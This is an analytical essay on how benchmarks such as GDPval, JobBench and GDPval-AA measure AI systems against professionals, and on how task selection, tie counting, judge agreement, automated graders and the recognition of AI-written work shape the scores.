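| Test | How model results affected the choice of tasks | Best score |
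|---|---|---|
| OccuBench | Dropped tasks always or never solved, and kept the hardest version | 79.6% |
| JobBench Main | Dropped tasks that agents couldn't nearly complete between them | 45.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | No such requirement in the original selection rules | 45.9% |
| GDPx | Aimed at tasks the best models rarely solve | 12% |

OccuBench has the most explicit filter against easy tasks and also the highest score in the table, so a reader can't infer from a low score how the builders chose the tasks. The table can't be used to measure how much each filter matters, because the tests differ in subject, scoring and the models tested.

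### How 12% and 70% can both be right

The same AI system can score very differently on two tests of professional work. GPT-5.4 has a win-or-tie rate of 83.0% on GDPval and 38.9% on JobBench Main. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 30.7% on GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks that Surge AI built from the documents professionals work with.

GDPx's 12% and GDPval's scores above 70% come from different tasks, so both could be accurate even if the same model had produced them. They also measure different things. On GDPval, an AI system can win with flawed work if the professional's work is worse. JobBench gives no credit for a chain of criteria unless the work meets all of them, regardless of how well a professional would have done.

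For the same reason, a score of 12% on the GDPx tasks doesn't mean the best model is 38 points below parity. The model is ahead of professionals if they would solve 8% of the tasks under the same conditions, and far behind if they would solve 90%. Mercor's accountants did poorly, so neither possibility can be ruled out.

Both results could also be wrong as measures of ordinary work, with GDPval too high and GDPx too low. Averaging them wouldn't fix this, since there's no evidence that the two errors are the same size.

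### What filtered tests are good for

Difficulty filtering keeps a test useful as AI systems improve. A task that every system passes can't show which one is better, and running it still costs money. Sun and colleagues put the average cost of one attempt by a leading agent at $3 to $10, and the running time at tens of minutes to hours. JobBench Main separates 36 combinations of models and software, with scores from 4.4% to 45.9%. Tasks that almost no system can do also give an early sign of new abilities when a system succeeds.

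Selecting tasks that models fail can make a benchmark too hard to be useful for comparing them. GDPx's finance and law tasks are currently little help in judging which model is better, because nearly all scores on them are zero. Tasks that models pass about half the time are usually best for telling them apart.

A filtered test can't measure what share of an ordinary week's work an AI system could do as well as a professional, because the builders removed much of the work it does well. It can also hide progress, since if the builders keep replacing solved tasks with harder ones, the best score could stay near 12% for years while AI systems take on more of the job.

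Builders could avoid much of this problem by keeping the tasks they discard and publishing scores on them. Suppose a builder drafts 1,000 tasks, drops 600 that a leading system passes 95% of the time, and reports the system's score of 12% on the other 400. The system's score on all 1,000 is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.12 ≈ 0.62. The builder could use the 12% to track progress on hard tasks and the 62% to describe performance on all the work that authors proposed. The 62% could still be too high for the job as a whole if those authors mostly proposed work that was easy to put in writing.

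## How judges' preferences become a score

To score GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited additional professionals from each occupation as judges. Their applications included a questionnaire about the occupation. The judges justified every choice in detail in writing, so there is evidence of both how often they preferred one deliverable to another and why.

### From nine comparisons to one percentage

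Three judges compare each of a brief's three AI deliverables with the professional's, making nine comparisons per brief. A comparison scores 1 if the judge prefers the AI deliverable, 0 if the judge prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues found that judges took 109 minutes on average the first time they assessed a given task. Even at an hour each, the 1,980 comparisons for one AI system would take about a year of full-time work.

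These comparisons provide less information than the same number of independent ones would, because all nine for a brief use the same professional's deliverable. If that professional did a poor job, the AI system can win all nine. For a system scoring near 50%, 1,980 independent comparisons would give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way. If the nine verdicts on each brief always matched, there would be only 220 independent results, and the margin would be almost 7 points. The real margin is somewhere in between.

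The score also depends on how OpenAI treats ties. The table applies four rules for counting ties to GPT-5.2 Thinking's published results, in which 21.1% of comparisons were ties. The last column shows what a system exactly as good as the professionals would score with the same share of ties.

| How a tie counts | GPT-5.2 Thinking | An equally good system |
|---|---|---|
| As a loss (the win rate) | 49.8% | 39.5% |
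| As half a win | 60.4% | 50% |
| Not counted at all | 63.1% | 50% |
| As a win (the win-or-tie rate) | 70.9% | 60.6% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking can score just below 50% or far above it on the same verdicts, depending on how ties are counted. Its lead over a system exactly as good as the professionals varies much less. It is about 10 points under three of the rules and 13 under the other. Counting a tie as half a win is probably the clearest choice, because parity is then 50% however many ties there are. The resulting score is also nearly the same as the 61.0% that OpenAI reports for its version without ties.

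How ties are counted also affects the launch results. Claude Opus 4.1's score of 47.6% included ties, so judges preferred the professional's work outright in 52.4% of comparisons. If a tenth of the comparisons were ties, counting each as half a win would lower the score to 42.6%, further from parity. The first version of the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues described 47.6% as "just over half the tasks", which they later corrected to "just under half".

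### How the author's choices reach the judge

Epoch AI notes that judges see only the task and the two deliverables. They therefore can't penalize a deliverable for ignoring something the task's author left out of the brief, unless they think of it themselves.

A published brief reproduced on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page asks a touring band's audio technician to draw a one-page stage plot for the venues. The brief describes each musician's equipment, puts the drummer's monitor at "about the 10 o'clock position" and explains how to number the outputs. A judge can check the plot against all of these details. But suppose venues on the real tour kept printing the plots in black and white, and crews misread anything marked only by color. If the author forgot to mention this, a judge would not mark down a plot that relied on color, even though that fault could delay a real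 show.

The author, who also makes the human deliverable, might remember the printing problem and use different line patterns instead of colors. A judge might prefer this plot because it is easier to read. Or the judge, who can't know why the author avoided color, might think it looks dull next to a colorful AI version. The author's knowledge of the original situation can therefore help the human deliverable, hurt it, or make no difference.

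Authors may have another advantage if they write the brief with a finished document in mind, because they will tend to ask for what the document contains. The human deliverable would then follow the instructions almost automatically, while an AI system has to work out what each one means. Reviewers could have weakened this advantage by asking for changes to the brief. Patwardhan and colleagues don't test for any of these effects, so it isn't clear whether the effects favor the professionals or the AI systems overall.

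### Why AI systems lost

Patwardhan and colleagues read some of the judges' justifications, found three broad kinds of failure, and used an AI model to sort the rest. The table adds up their more detailed categories. Each figure is a percentage of all the system's deliverables, including those that won.

| Reason | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to follow instructions | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
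| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Total | 14.8% | 18.1% | 32.9% | 34.8% |

Failing to follow instructions was the most common problem for all four systems. They mostly left out something the brief required, such as a section, a chart or an entire file. Gemini and Grok often promised files they didn't provide. Factual errors were much less common.

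However, the labels don't explain most of Claude Opus 4.1's losses. It lost 52.4% of its comparisons, but only 14.8% of its deliverables have a label. In the first version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues say they left the label blank when a judge's reason was unclear. Perhaps many judges thought the professional had done a better job but couldn't point to a particular mistake.

The labels are also somewhat unstable. In the first version, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting and had the fewest problems with instructions. In the later figures, it has more trouble with instructions than with formatting, and Claude has the fewest instruction failures.

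Judges who have only the brief to compare against will notice a missing section but not a report that would have annoyed the real client. None of the categories covers misunderstanding the wider situation, so the table can't show that AI systems rarely make this mistake at work.

Appearance affected the verdicts as well. GPT-5 often produced PDFs with stray black squares, so Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling it to turn its files into images and inspect them before submitting. The squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The prompt also told GPT-5 to check that it had followed the instructions, so better formatting may not account for the whole gain.

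### How bad the losing work was

A pairwise verdict records which deliverable is better, but not by how much. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost.

| Rating | Meaning | Share of GPT-5's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Model better | The new expert disagreed with the original judge | 23% |
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, but the professional's work was stronger | About 48% |
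| Bad | Not fit for use | About 26% |
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong | About 3% |

So a loss often meant that GPT-5's work was usable but less good. But a catastrophic deliverable, such as one with a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud, counts as one loss, just like a report that lacks a helpful detail. GPT-5 lost no more than 61% of its comparisons, so catastrophic losses made up at most about 2% of its work. For a pharmacist or a lawyer, catastrophic errors in 2% of the work could outweigh many slightly better documents.

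The experts didn't rate the professionals' deliverables in this way, so we can't tell whether 2% is worse than the human rate. They also didn't rate GPT-5's winning deliverables, and some of the original judges might have missed a dangerous error in those. It would also be a mistake to move the 23% from losses to wins without re-rating the wins, because a second look would presumably have reversed some of those too.

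The design in Salinas (2026) avoids part of this problem. Law professors wrote questions about contract law, then compared answers by other professors and by AI systems without knowing which was which. They chose the answer they would rather give a student and flagged any that would be harmful for teaching. A study like this can report preferences and serious failures separately, for both people and AI.

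### How much the judges agree

Patwardhan and colleagues measure agreement by taking two judges' scores for the same deliverable, H₁ and H₂, and averaging over all pairs:

agreement = E[1 − |H₁ − H₂|]

A pair of judges scores 1 if they give the same verdict, 0.5 if only one calls a tie, and 0 if they pick opposite winners. The average score was 70.8%.

This sounds fairly high, but judges who chose at random would also agree quite often. Suppose that each judge, without looking at the deliverables, gave the AI system a win 40% of the time, a tie 20% of the time and a loss 40% of the time. The chance that they picked opposite winners would be 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32. The chance that exactly one of them called a tie would be 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and this costs only half a point. Their expected agreement would be:

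1 − (0.32 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.5) = 0.52

The real judges' agreement was 18.8 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 48, or about 39% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. That 39% is called a weighted kappa, and it is low for a measurement that depends on experts recognizing better work.

The true figure may be lower still, because chance agreement rises when one side wins most of the time. If judges gave an AI system 10% wins, 5% ties and 85% losses, random verdicts in those proportions would agree 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest systems, which they attribute to those systems' work being easier to tell apart from a professional's. That is probably true, but some of the extra agreement is due to chance. Their 70.8% average includes these weak systems, so 52% is probably too low a baseline for it.

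Judges can disagree without any of them being wrong. One financial manager may want a short memo, while another wants every assumption written out. If the judges' tastes vary as much as real clients' do, their average verdict is still a reasonable estimate of how often a client would prefer the AI system's work.

### How disagreement can look like parity

If some verdicts are mistakes, though, they pull the win rate toward 50%. Ignore ties for a moment, and suppose that a judge recognizes the better deliverable in a share q of comparisons and otherwise tosses a coin. Then:

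measured win rate = q × true win rate + (1 − q) / 2

In this model, the kappa for two judges is q² when wins and losses are about equally common. A kappa of 0.39 gives q ≈ 0.63, so an AI system that really did better work on 90% of tasks would have a measured win rate of about 75%, and one that did better work on only 20% would get 31%. Judges who couldn't tell good work from bad would put every system at 50%, which a chart would show as perfect parity with professionals.

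Using three judges doesn't solve this if each verdict counts separately. The score becomes more precise because random errors partly cancel out, but on average it is still too close to 50%. Taking the majority verdict of the three would help. In this model, a single judge is right about 81% of the time and a majority of three about 91%.

Counting ties as wins can move a system's score from below 50% to above it, which random guessing by unsure judges can't do. Suppose judges call a tie whenever they are unsure, which is 21% of the time, and otherwise choose correctly. A system that does better work on 40% of tasks would have a win-or-tie rate of 0.79 × 0.4 + 0.21 ≈ 53%. It would appear to have passed parity even though the professionals were usually better.

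Mistaken verdicts also make task selection bias harder to detect. In the invented job from the beginning, an AI system's measured win rate was 0.66 on the written tasks, while its true average was 0.46. With judges as unreliable as those in the coin-toss model, the two figures would be about 0.60 and 0.47. The gap would shrink from 20 points to 13, even though the choice of tasks was just as skewed. Anyone who compares win rates on two kinds of work will therefore tend to underestimate how differently AI systems perform on them.

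### Automated judges

GDPval's automated grader, which uses GPT-5, agreed with human judges 65.7% of the time. Using the same 52% baseline for chance agreement, that is about 29% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, compared with 39% for two humans. The grader also receives a rubric. Experts wrote the rubrics, another person from the task's occupation reviewed them, and Patwardhan and colleagues refined them with an AI model.

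The grader also has no internet access, runs only Python, and has trouble with sounds other than speech. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because it often couldn't grade them, or couldn't grade them reliably.

More seriously, the grader's judgments match those of human judges less closely on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that AI models often favor their own answers. If the grader also favors OpenAI's deliverables over the professionals', its scores will show OpenAI's models reaching parity too early. OpenAI didn't identify the judges behind the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scores, so it would be useful to know whether this grader contributed to them.

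*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used a different automated judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to compare AI work with human deliverables on all 220 tasks. The judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be as low as 56% or as high as 87%. Among Gemini and two other AI judges, each pair gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time. This agreement is reassuring about consistency, but it might also reflect tastes the AI judges share.

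Their study also shows how much the score depends on whether the human experts used AI. The open-weight model GLM 5.2 matched or beat experts who worked alone about twice as often as it matched or beat experts who used AI. The standard for "parity with professionals" is therefore changing as more professionals use AI.

### Ratings against other AI systems

GDPval-AA compares AI systems with one another on the briefs in the gold subset. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each system works in a sandbox where it can run code and search the web, and has up to 250 turns to finish. One of three AI judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) then receives the brief, the reference files and two anonymous deliverables, and decides the comparison.

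Artificial Analysis first pairs each system with a wide range of opponents, and later with systems of similar strength, because close contests are more informative. It then finds the set of Elo ratings that best fits all the results, counting a tie as half a win for each side. On the usual Elo scale, the probability that a judge prefers system A to system B depends only on the difference between their ratings, R:

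P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. The current version, 2.1, also adjusts for judges' mistakes.

The formula would give the same probabilities if every rating were 500 points higher, so somebody has to fix one of them. Version 2.1 sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 1,600. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1,866, so a reliable judge would prefer its work to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's about 82% of the time. But if every AI system, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, improved equally, the ratings wouldn't change, even though the systems would all be closer to parity with professionals or further past it.

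For a few months, the scale had a human reference point. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 2 in June, it set human performance at 1,000 and put GPT-5.5 at 1,531. By the usual formula, a 531-point lead means a score of about 96% against the professionals, counting ties as half a win. At that score, GPT-5.5 could lose at most about 4.5% of comparisons with them, but it lost 15.1% in OpenAI's own results.

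Both results put GPT-5.5 well ahead, but they differ too much to be measuring the same thing. The AI judges and the larger number of turns might explain some of the difference. Ratings are also less reliable when the gap is this large, because a few wins by the weaker side can change them a lot. The business professor Ethan Mollick objected to version 2 at the time because of its AI judges and unclear human rating, according to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026).

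Rating a model against other AI systems is still useful for tracking progress. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model on examples of a stronger AI system completing professional tasks. They built 112,686 of these tasks, covering 612 occupations. The model's GDPval-AA rating rose from 879 to 1,565, so a reliable judge would prefer its work to the original model's about 98% of the time.

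The way Zeng and colleagues built their training tasks could also make task selection bias worse. They had an AI system attempt each task, repaired those with missing or inconsistent information, and discarded any they couldn't fix. This makes sense for training, since a model can't learn much from an impossible task, but it gives the model practice on self-contained tasks, which GDPval also required. If developers train mainly on this kind of work, AI systems will improve most on the tasks tests are most likely to include, and scores will rise faster than performance on the rest of the job.

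### Preferences and pass-or-fail rubrics

Many other tests use a rubric instead of a comparison, and a new system can do better on one measure but worse on the other. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA, which means an AI judge would prefer the older system's work about 56% of the time. But on GDP.pdf, GPT-6 Astra met every criterion in 31% of its attempts, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

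These tests use different tasks, but AA-Briefcase shows the same split within one test. Artificial Analysis scores its deliverables with a pass-or-fail rubric and compares pairs of them on the quality of their analysis and presentation. GPT-6 Astra improved on the rubric and in analysis but got worse at presentation. Judges who must choose a single winner have to weigh these against each other, and some will give presentation a lot of weight. Artificial Analysis also observed that GPT-6 Astra took only 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have done less to polish its files.

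Scoring by rubric can be much stricter than scoring by preference. Harvey LAB-AA, the legal test, has between 44 and 90 criteria per task, and Artificial Analysis gives credit only to work that meets all of them. A deliverable also gets zero if it contains a material hallucination, such as a quotation that isn't in the case documents. Work that misses one criterion therefore scores the same as work that misses them all, so Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of work that misses no more than one or two.

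A rubric score alone can't establish parity, but rubrics have an advantage for testing context because they can include facts that the brief doesn't mention. In Surge AI's tax assignment about Anna's condo, for example, the person who wrote the criteria knew about the deadline that Anna hadn't asked about and could require every deliverable to mention it. A judge with only Anna's request, her records and two polished letters would have to find the deadline without help, and a judge who missed it could prefer the letter that left it out.

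## Whether judges can tell which work is the AI's

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the blinding in GDPval's comparisons was incomplete. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but left the style and content alone, so judges may have guessed where the work came from.

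This biases the score only if judges recognize the AI system's work and then treat it differently. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report asking judges to guess which work was the AI's, so evidence on both points has to come from other studies, most of which used short texts instead of spreadsheets or slide decks.

### Clues available to GDPval's judges

OpenAI told everyone who took part what the project was for, so the judges presumably knew they were comparing AI work with human work. At launch, each occupation needed 315 comparisons across seven AI systems, and a judge who made many of these could have learned each system's habits. According to the first version of the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues, judges ranked "two or more" deliverables at a time. If two AI deliverables with similar wording and layout appeared next to one from a professional, the professional's work would stand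 out.

Some clues were visual. Anyone who had seen a few of GPT-5's PDFs would have recognized others by their black squares. The prompt that removed the squares also told GPT-5 to avoid emojis and nonstandard bullet points, because they display badly on some computers. Such symbols can also be a sign of chatbot writing. Some of the improvement in GPT-5's win rate with this prompt may therefore have come from making its files harder to recognize, although better formatting is the simpler explanation.

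### How well people recognize AI work

Some people who often use chatbots for writing are very good at recognizing AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine people to read nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and AI models wrote the other half using the same headlines.

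In the first batch of 60 articles, four readers who didn't use AI for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also 52% of the human ones, which is little better than guessing. Five readers who often used AI for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and only 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles. They had no training for the task and relied on overused words such as "crucial", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings.

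This shows what is possible more than what is typical, because Russell and colleagues found one excellent reader and then recruited four more with a similar background. Yet one of the five caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a new model at the time. GDPval's scoring has no majority vote to reduce the effect of such differences.

Studies of professionals give much more mixed results. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, several of which used documents closer to GDPval's.

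| Document | Who judged it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Personal statements for a physical therapy program | 2 admissions raters | 97% and 99% |
| Structured reports on spine scans | 5 medical professionals | 78% |
| Half-marathon training plans | 6 runners and coaches | 67% |
| Personal statements for medical school | 17 admissions readers | 56% |
| Surgery manuscripts | 20 surgeons | 54% |
| Translations from English to Arabic | 20 university instructors | 28% |

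Ramos concludes that people generally don't reliably beat chance at telling which work is the AI's. But many of the panels were tiny, and Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of raters, not the number of documents. By that method, two raters who were right 98% of the time would have a margin of error reaching down to about 33%, so they couldn't count as better than chance. The review is good evidence that accuracy varies a lot, but weaker evidence that professionals can't tell which work is the AI's.

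One of the studies in the review suggests that people are better at recognizing AI when they expect it. Participants correctly identified whether they had been chatting with an AI system or a person 85% of the time if the researchers had warned them that it might be AI, and 52% of the time otherwise. The study had only 21 participants, but GDPval's judges, like the participants who were warned, knew that they might be looking at AI's work.

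How easily judges recognize AI work also depends on which system produced it. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), student evaluators often mistook Claude 3's case summaries for a person's work, but found GPT-4's and Llama 2's easier to identify. If recognition affects verdicts, it could change how AI systems rank as well as how close they come to parity.

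In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 ordinary readers couldn't distinguish AI-written news from human-written news. GDPval's judges probably fall between these readers and Russell's five experts in their ability to recognize AI work, depending on how much they use chatbots.

### Whether recognition changes verdicts

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports an experiment much like GDPval's comparisons. Twenty-eight writers from leading US creative writing programs wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, and AI models got the same instructions. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of passages blind. No writer judged a pair that included their own work.

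Chakrabarty and colleagues' odds ratios imply that the expert writers chose the AI passage for its quality about 27% of the time, and general readers about 57%. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, the experts chose the AI passage 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the original AI passages but 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

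Before fine-tuning, the experts were less likely to choose a passage the more strongly Pangram, an AI detector, flagged it. The general readers did not show this pattern. The experts may have rejected passages they recognized as AI, but Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how recognizable a passage was with software, not by asking the judges. Fine-tuning also removed clichés, so the experts may instead have preferred better writing.

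Experiments that vary the label avoid this problem because only the stated source of the work changes. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose between literary passages by a human and by AI. They chose the AI passage about 48% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% of the time when the labels were swapped.

Whether people expect a mix of AI and human work also seems to matter. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only if participants believed they were seeing both AI-written and human-written profiles. Everyone who judges a GDPval comparison sees both AI and human work.

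The best evidence on professional work suggests that judges don't rate work lower when they are told its author used AI. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code. They randomly labeled each piece as the work of a junior or senior colleague, written with or without AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, but engineers rated the same code lower when it was labeled as a junior colleague's work.

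Of these engineers, 97.8% themselves used AI to write code. Butler and colleagues contrast this with an experiment at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI 9% less competent. That penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI, so distrust may fade as a profession gets used to it. However, the Microsoft label described a person using a tool, whereas the AI system produces its GDPval deliverables alone. Some engineers may also not have noticed the label.

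### Reasons for bias in either direction

A judge who recognizes AI work might mark it down for several reasons. *Know Your Author* (2026) points out that people often infer quality from effort, so a report that took an AI system minutes may seem less valuable than one that took a professional seven hours. Some judges might also want their own profession to win, though nobody has shown that this happened in GDPval.

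A judge might instead trust AI work more, for example by assuming that a computer has done the sums correctly. The evidence for this is weaker. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports the opposite effect, although findings about social media posts and news may not apply to spreadsheets.

Polish can raise an AI system's score even when the judge doesn't know who did the work. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), 100 people in the UK rated how confident they would be acting on legal advice, from 1 to 9. Those who didn't know the source gave GPT-4o's advice 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. Among those who did know, the ratings were 7.42 and 7.30, and the difference was no longer significant. Knowing the source seems to have raised the lawyers' ratings more than GPT-4o's, but the evidence for this change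 is thin.

Nobody checked whether the advice was correct. GPT-4o's answers were shorter and used more complex language, and the researchers suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. GDPval's judges work in the occupation, so fluent writing should impress them less than it impresses lay readers, but it may still sway them when a factual error would take hours to find.

### How large the effect could be

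A simple model shows how recognition and distrust combine. Let w₀ be an AI system's win rate if judges had no idea who made what, and let a be the share of comparisons in which a judge correctly guesses which deliverable is the AI's. Suppose that believing a deliverable is AI work lowers its chance of winning by d. A correct guess then costs the AI system d. A wrong guess gains it d, because the judge marks down the professional instead:

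measured win rate = w₀ − d × a + d × (1 − a) = w₀ − d × (2a − 1)

If judges guess at random, a is 0.5 and the distrust cancels out, however strong it is. Swapping the labels in the literary experiment made every correct belief wrong, which raised the AI passages' share by 2d. That increase was 13.7 points, so d was about 6.9 points. The table uses this value for different levels of recognition.

| How often judges guess correctly | Similar to | Effect on the AI win rate |
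|---|---|---|
| 50% | Random guessing | 0 |
| 59% | Lay readers of the legal advice | −1.2 points |
| 94% | Russell's frequent chatbot users | −6.0 points |
| 100% | Correct labels on everything | −6.9 points |

These figures come from literary writing, where people may care more about who the author is, so the effect on a compliance report may well be smaller. If GDPval's judges were like Microsoft's engineers, d would be close to zero and recognizing the AI's work wouldn't matter.

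A penalty of several points would have mattered at launch, when Claude Opus 4.1 was just short of the 50% line. It matters less for later systems. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored about 10 points higher than a system only as good as the professionals would. If judges distrusted AI work, its real lead was larger, and if they were biased toward it by 7 points, its real lead was smaller but still there. If judges' distrust faded between September and December 2025, that could also explain a small part of the rise in scores, but not most of it.

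### Automated judges aren't blind either

AI judges can recognize AI text better than most people can. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell who wrote a single text. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 English texts by people. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

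Language models' ability to recognize AI writing is fairly new. On a smaller sample that included AI-edited text, GPT-4o was 55% accurate in judging who wrote the prose, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Desai and colleagues used stories, essays, news and academic writing, so accuracy might be lower for spreadsheets.

Recognition also seems to influence AI judges more than people. In *The human-authorship halo*, swapping the labels raised the AI passages' share by 34.3 points when AI models were judging, two and a half times the effect on people. This preference for human work would lower AI systems' scores against professionals, while AI models' tendency to favor their own answers would raise them. Nobody knows which effect is stronger in an automated grader.

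Some researchers have tried to limit the problem. Zeng and colleagues told their GDPval-AA judge not to infer a model's identity from style, filenames or self-description. That may stop the judge from mentioning a guess, but the style remains just as recognizable. Zeinali and colleagues gave their judge cleaned-up text from each deliverable, which should remove some clues, but also images of the files, which would keep any clues in the layout.

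### A test that would settle it

To measure how often judges recognize AI work, OpenAI could start by asking each judge, after the verdict, which deliverable they think was the AI's and how confident they are. Asking beforehand might prompt judges to look for clues. Confidence matters because a judge's distrust depends on what they believe, even if they are wrong. In Russell's study, readers whose accuracy was close to chance still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The two questions would take judges very little time.

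The obvious next step is to compare the AI system's win rate when judges recognized its work with its win rate when they didn't. On its own, this comparison is misleading, because poor work is also easier to recognize. Suppose that judges have no prejudice at all, and that half of an AI system's deliverables are good and half are poor. The good ones win 70% of the time and judges recognize 40% of them. The poor ones win 20% of the time and judges recognize 80% of them. Then:

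win rate when recognized = (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 37%

win rate when not recognized = (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2) ≈ 58%

The gap of 21 points looks like strong distrust, but it comes entirely from the quality of the work.

Judges' opinions of the work can also shape their guesses. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people guessed whether each of 50 pictures was by a person or AI, and most also named a favorite. People were 22 points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favorite, whether it was by AI or a person. A judge who prefers a deliverable may likewise conclude that the professional made it. Asking for the guess after the verdict makes this more likely, so the guesses can measure whether judges recognize the AI's work, but not how that recognition affects the score.

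To measure how much distrust of AI lowers its win rate, researchers have to change what judges believe about who did the work without changing its quality. One way is to normalize the style of both deliverables by giving them the same template, fonts and punctuation and removing any references to being an AI. Another professional would check that the facts, figures and recommendations were unchanged. Judges would then see either the original pair or the normalized pair, chosen at random. If they recognized the AI's work less often in the normalized pairs and its win rate rose, distrust would be a likely cause of the lower win rate in the original pairs.

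But a good layout is part of good work, and normalizing it removes an advantage that one side may have earned. If the AI system's win rate fell after normalizing, judges might have been swayed by its polish, or they might have rightly preferred a clearer document. A third group of judges could therefore see the original files with source labels, half of them swapped. The files would be identical, so any difference in judgments between correct and swapped labels would come from judges' beliefs about who did the work. The researchers would need to explain the deception afterwards, and some judges might not believe the labels.

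This wouldn't have to be much larger than the original evaluation. Detecting a 7-point difference between two versions takes about 800 independent comparisons of each, and OpenAI already makes 1,980 for one AI system. Comparisons on the same brief aren't fully independent, but using every version with every brief would remove much of the resulting noise.

### How the choice of tasks could affect recognition

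The choice of tasks may affect how easily judges can identify AI work. A compliance checklist or a nursing care plan has a conventional format, so a professional and an AI system are likely to produce similar documents. A farewell speech for a colleague needs a personal voice and details only someone who was there would know. If task authors mostly choose tasks with conventional formats, judges may recognize AI work less often in the test than they would across the whole job.

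This is a hypothesis, and the evidence is mixed. In Ramos's review, the only two text studies in which people clearly beat chance used stories and conversation, not reports, manuscripts or application statements. But most studies of technical documents had very few raters, which makes a clear result less likely. The individual results are also inconsistent. Medical professionals did fairly well on highly structured scan reports, while admissions readers did very well on one set of personal statements and poorly on another.

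A more complete brief should also give judges fewer clues about which work is the AI's. If the author's own deliverable mentions a local detail that the brief leaves out, such as a venue's habit of printing stage plots in black and white, a judge may take it as a sign that a person did the work.

If judges distrust AI work, and conventional tasks make that work harder to identify, AI systems would score higher on conventional tasks than on more personal ones for work of equal quality. If judges instead give AI work extra credit, AI systems would score lower on conventional tasks. OpenAI could check the first part of the hypothesis by sorting the 220 published tasks by how conventional their format is, before looking at any results, and then comparing how often judges identify the AI deliverable in each group.

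## Why results differ so much between occupations

The overall GDPval scores don't show how widely results vary between occupations. In the launch results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 81% on tasks for counter and rental clerks and 2% on tasks for audio and video technicians, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*. Each figure is based on five briefs, and a different group of people wrote the briefs for each occupation, so the gap may not mean that clerks' work is easier for AI than technicians' work.

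### The spread at launch

Patwardhan and colleagues present these results in charts, without a table of values. In government, retail and wholesale, the strongest models of 2025 came close to parity. In some other sectors, every model had a low win rate. Results varied much more between individual occupations. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 76% on tasks for shipping, receiving and inventory clerks, but 17% on tasks for industrial engineers and for film and video editors. Gizmodo also lists sales managers and software developers among the occupations where AI systems did well, and pharmacists and financial managers among those where they did poorly.

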